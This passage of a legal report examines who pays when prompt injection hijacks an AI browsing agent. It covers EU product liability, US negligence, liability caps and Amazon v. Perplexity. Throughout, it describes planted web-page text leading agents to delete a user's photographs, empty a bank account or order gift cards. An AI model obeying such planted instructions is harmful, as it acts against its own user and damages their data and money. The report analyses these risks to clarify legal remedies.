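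TinyFish found no dispute code for agent purchases in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, and no standard place in a dispute file for the user's instructions or the agent's record of its decisions. TinyFish's *Four Stories About the Same Purchase* adds that public documents don't explain how banks should weigh records from an agent's maker against the cardholder's version of events.

Companies have begun to offer ways to fill part of this gap. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026) proposes recording the page on which a user sets up an agent and accepts its spending limits. This would help a shop show that the user authorised the agent, but it would not help the user show that someone else later took control of it. The user needs the agent's own records for that, and the company holding them may be reluctant to provide evidence that its defences failed, especially if the user could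 then bring a claim against it.

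## Claims against the maker of the agent: the EU directive and US law

When a bank refuses to refund a purchase made by a hijacked agent, or a hijack damages something other than money, the user can try to recover the loss from the company that made the agent. For example, planted text might make an agent permanently delete ten years of family photographs from the user's online storage, or send the user's entire bank balance of €8,000 to a stranger.

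A European Union law that takes effect on 9 December 2026 should give the first user a fairly strong claim against the maker, but it probably gives the second user none. Users in the United States would usually have to prove that the maker was careless, and even if they won, the terms of service might limit them to very little compensation.

### Software as a product

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, replaces one from 1985. Manufacturers must pay for certain kinds of harm that their defective products cause, even if they took reasonable care. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's computer or the maker's servers, and the text gives AI systems as an example. The directive covers a free AI browser if a company supplies it commercially, but not an open-source agent that volunteers develop outside any business.

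Information is not a product, so a page containing an injection isn't one either. The user has to show that the agent was defective.

If one company builds its agent on another's model and a defect in the model causes the harm, the user can claim the full loss from either company. If the maker is outside the EU, the user can also claim against the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU.

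The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers those that reached it "before that date". As worded, neither covers a product launched on 9 December itself. AI browsers already on the market start out under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

However, a substantial modification can turn an old product into a new one. Unless other safety rules set their own test, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must change or increase the danger. A routine security patch would not meet this test, but giving an assistant that could only summarise pages the power to click and pay probably would, unless the maker had planned for it from the start.

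### When an agent is defective

Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the particular user expected. It must also consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, and a security vulnerability alone can make a product defective.

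The maker's best argument is that nobody knows how to build an agent that resists every injection, so the public is not entitled to expect one. The user can reply that the public may still expect existing precautions, such as a confirmation before an agent permanently deletes thousands of files. A claim would be stronger if the maker had left out a common precaution, or had failed to fix a flaw reported months earlier, as LayerX says several makers did.

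A claimant could not prove a defect just by showing that a rival's agent has a lower attack success rate. A court cannot find a product defective solely because a better one exists. The rival's safeguards could still help to show what was possible.

The maker must also allow for inattentive users. Under the directive, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as losing concentration while operating machinery. A user who approves the twentieth confirmation request of the day without reading it is making much the same mistake.

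### Getting the evidence

A bank has no obvious power to demand an agent maker's records, but a court applying the directive does. A claim over the photographs might go like this:

1. The user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the storage service's record of the deletions and a saved copy of the malicious page.
2. The court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the maker to present technical evidence in an understandable form.
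3. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. If the maker complies but the case is still too complex for the user to prove, the user only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the loss.
5. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The fourth step suits claims about AI particularly well. The directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret its binding articles, give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

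The maker could also ask for disclosure of the user's settings and browsing records. The maker only has to disclose evidence it has, so if it kept no record of the agent's steps, the user may learn little. A court would presume the agent defective if another law required it to keep such records and it could not, but the directive itself does not require them.

### The maker's defences

A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the maker's control. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not just what the maker knew. Researchers had publicly demonstrated indirect prompt injection by 2023, so this defence looks weak for a browsing agent.

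The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone could have fixed it. The maker could argue that it had never seen this particular injection, but if the defect is a general tendency to obey text on web pages, the makers themselves have described it. The lack of a fix may still help the maker, but only in the earlier argument about how much safety the public can expect. Member states may also restrict or remove the defence under certain conditions.

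Makers of ordinary goods can argue that a defect arose after the product left the factory, but this defence seldom works for software that the maker still controls. An agent maker remains responsible for a defect that an update introduces, and for one that persists because the maker failed to supply a necessary security update.

The maker also can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the harm, the maker still owes the full amount, and the directive's recitals mention a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The user's fault can reduce the award, for example if the user negligently failed to install an update. A maker might argue that a user who turned off confirmations was also at fault, and the user would answer that the maker offered the setting and could foresee its use.

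Under the directive, the maker cannot limit or exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, including through its terms of service. Warnings also give the maker little protection, because according to the recitals they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

### The photographs and the bank account

The directive allows compensation only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The table lists several losses that a hijack could cause and shows whether each would be covered if the user proved a defect.

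| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Family photographs deleted, with no other copy | Yes |
| Photographs deleted, but the user can restore them free of charge | Usually no material loss to compensate |
| Deleted photographs that the user also used for paid work | No |
| Photographs copied by a stranger but not deleted | No, though data protection law may apply |
| €8,000 sent from a bank account | Very probably not |
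| A medically certified psychological illness caused by the hijack | Yes, as a personal injury |

The user who lost the photographs has a strong claim on liability, but it may be worth less than they expect. They can recover the cost of restoring the photographs, so if a data recovery firm charges €400, the maker should owe €400. If nobody can restore them, the amount is harder to predict, because family photographs have almost no market value. Compensation for distress depends on national law, so the same loss might bring a substantial award in one country and very little in another.

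The emptied account, by contrast, is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data. The transfer did not damage any property, and the bank's data correctly records that the money has gone. The binding list does not include pure economic loss, and the recitals state that it should not trigger liability by itself.

The user probably could not recover the €8,000 by adding it to another claim. If the theft caused a certified illness, the maker might have to pay for treatment and lost wages, but not for the stolen money, because the illness did not cause that loss. Likewise, if one hijack both deleted the photographs and emptied the account, only the loss of the photographs would be covered.

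The directive leaves the user free to claim a refund from the bank under payment law, or to sue the maker under national law for breach of contract or negligence. In a negligence claim, the user could not rely on the directive's rules that make proof easier. The European Commission proposed similar rules for such claims in a separate AI Liability Directive, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Which countries have adopted it

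Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and progress has been slow. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third of the 27 states had published draft bills. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, France and Spain had not begun by the end of 2025. Italy's government had obtained the power to adopt the rules but had not published a draft.

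These counts cover draft laws and are now months old. Covington (2025) last updated its survey of member states on 17 August 2026, which left parliaments almost four months to act before the 9 December deadline. The surveys therefore don't show which states will be ready by then, and a user with a claim would have to check the law of the country concerned.

If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, the user with the deleted photographs generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't always read an old statute as covering deleted data. The user might be able to seek compensation from the state for its delay, but that would be a separate and harder case.

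### Negligence in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the directive, and state law governs most claims of this kind. To prove negligence, the user must show that the maker owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and by that failure caused a loss that the law compensates.

Under Judge Learned Hand's test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant who omits a precaution fails to take reasonable care if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss.

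Suppose an agent has a million users, and each year hijacks delete the photographs of one user in 50,000, or 20 people. If each loss is worth $3,000, the expected harm is $60,000 a year. On these figures alone, it would be worth adding a confirmation before mass deletion that prevents all of this harm and costs $25,000 a year, including users' time, but not a redesign costing $2 million. Courts seldom calculate this precisely, and nobody has published a reliable value of *P* for browsing agents.

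The maker will probably point out that a criminal planted the text. In US law, a later act by someone else can break the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. Lawyers call such an act a superseding cause. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, a crime often has this effect, but not if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

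Courts have applied similar reasoning to landlords. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.* (1970), the court held a landlord responsible after an intruder assaulted and robbed a tenant in the hallway of an apartment block. The landlord knew of earlier crimes there and had let security decline. An agent maker that knows strangers plant instructions on web pages is in a comparable position if it leaves out a reasonable safeguard. Unlike a landlord, who can fit a working lock, the maker can argue that no adequate protection exists for a language model. The user would therefore have a stronger argument that the agent should have asked for confirmation before acting than that the model should have resisted the planted instructions.

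Even a user who overcomes this argument may not collect the full amount. Some states let a jury divide responsibility among everyone at fault, including people who are not in court. If the jury assigned 70% to an unidentified attacker, the user might recover only 30% of the damages from the maker. The EU directive does not allow that reduction.

A claim for the emptied account faces much the same obstacle in the US as in Europe. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and the California Supreme Court confirmed its version of the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Courts make exceptions, particularly where the parties have a special relationship, but a user who has a contract with the maker may have to rely on the contract instead. A claim for the deleted photographs might avoid the rule, though courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts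 as damaged property.

Most states also have strict liability for defective products, which does not depend on carelessness. US courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed, but a case about a browsing agent would involve different facts. Strict liability usually excludes purely financial loss too.

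### What a public warning does to the claim

OpenAI's statement that the risk is likely to persist, and similar warnings from Anthropic and Google, would help both sides in a US court.

The user can cite these public warnings as evidence that the maker foresaw hijacks. A company that told the public to expect an attack would struggle to argue that the same attack was an extraordinary event that broke the chain of causation. A maker's internal test results might be even more useful, because they could show that it knew how often a particular safeguard failed.

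The maker can argue that a warning shows the user knew of the risk and accepted it, or at least shares the blame. This argument is more convincing if the warning was specific. If the agent displayed "This setting lets the agent delete files without asking" and the user switched it on and then lost photographs, a jury might well hold the user partly responsible. A general statement that prompt injection remains unsolved gives the user much less to act on, because the user cannot see which page contains planted text.

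A warning also doesn't excuse a maker from taking precautions that were cheap and effective. It is a weak defence against people who never saw it. If the deleted album also held the only copies of a sister's wedding photographs, the sister has not accepted any risk.

A maker's reassuring statements can weaken its legal position. Google has warned that its safeguards guarantee nothing, and its lawyers would quote that warning. But Google has also said that it tests the safeguards to make sure they are "ironclad", which a user's lawyer would quote.

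### Terms of service

US companies can limit their liability by contract more than the EU directive permits. A common clause caps liability at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 for a loss of $8,000. Many contracts also require private arbitration and forbid customers to sue as a group, so few people would find such a claim worth bringing.

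California does not let a company use these clauses to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury, and its courts have refused to enforce some waivers of liability for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care). A maker that knew of a working attack on its product and ignored it for months might come close to gross negligence. The clauses also generally bind only people who agreed to them, so they should not limit the sister's claim.

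Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity dated 31 October 2025, alleged that Perplexity's terms disclaimed responsibility for the security of users' data. Amazon was about to sue Perplexity and had a strong incentive to describe the terms unfavourably. But *Agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, warns more generally that customers may have very little recourse under their contracts if an agent goes wrong.

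### AB 316 and the SAFE AI Act

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the user whose photographs were deleted sues the maker, the maker therefore can't argue that the model deleted them on its own.

AB 316 removes only one defence. After a hijack, the maker's natural defence is that a criminal caused the harm, and the law still allows it. The maker can also present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The user still has to prove negligence or another ground for the claim.

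AB 316 can also limit the user's defences, because the user was "using" AI too. If a hijacked agent sends a client's confidential file to a stranger, the client might sue the user. The user could not argue in defence that the agent acted autonomously, but could still argue that the attacker and the maker were at fault.

A proposal in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could cover a hijack, since the developer didn't intend it. But the attacker did, and a developer could argue that the rule concerns models that misbehave without outside interference. The user, as the developer's own customer, may not count as a third party. The sister and the client fit that description better. The Act is still a discussion draft, and its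 definitions could change.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

None of these laws settles whether a user can give an agent permission to enter a website that forbids it. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity has produced the most important US ruling on that question so far.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have Comet's assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

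Amazon could rely on an earlier decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held that a platform could revoke a company's access even though users had willingly shared their logins with that company (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney followed this approach and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon while the case continued. In her view, permission from the user did not amount to authorisation from Amazon (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)).

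The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The judges found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because the user had done so with Perplexity's software. They wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They did not decide that a user's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could make ordinary users of agents into criminals.

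The ruling concerns only a preliminary order and two hacking laws. The judges said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims such as negligence. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result depended on traffic passing through the user's own computer. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that runs on its maker's servers. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine exactly what each maker does for its users, with no clear line at which the maker becomes responsible for the access.

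Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026)). The new complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law.

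For now, a maker like Perplexity is probably not liable under the CFAA if the user has permitted the agent's access, but Amazon does not have to admit the agent. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has also begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, and shows users a message saying that unauthorised agents violate its terms. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that those terms are addressed to Amazon's customers, not to companies such as Perplexity, so any breach may be the customer's.

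### An agent with nobody's permission

A hijacked agent does not fit the Ninth Circuit's reasoning well. Suppose a user asks Comet to summarise a blog post, and text planted in the post causes it to go to Amazon and order gift cards. Amazon forbids the agent, and the user never asked it to go there. If the agent is only a tool, then arguably the attacker used it to reach Amazon and could be liable for hacking. This does not help the user much unless somebody can find the attacker.

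The user is unlikely to have broken the CFAA, which requires intentional access, but Amazon's contract conditions are broader. IAPP quotes them as covering customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". Someone who installed Comet and stayed logged in to Amazon may have allowed its deployment in this sense without wanting the visit, and could have their account suspended as well as losing the money.

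In a negligence case, the maker might cite the Ninth Circuit to argue that whatever the tool did was the user's act. That argument is weaker because the judges refused to decide tort claims. Calling the agent a tool also raises the question of whether the maker built it with reasonable care, which the judges did not decide in their ruling on access.
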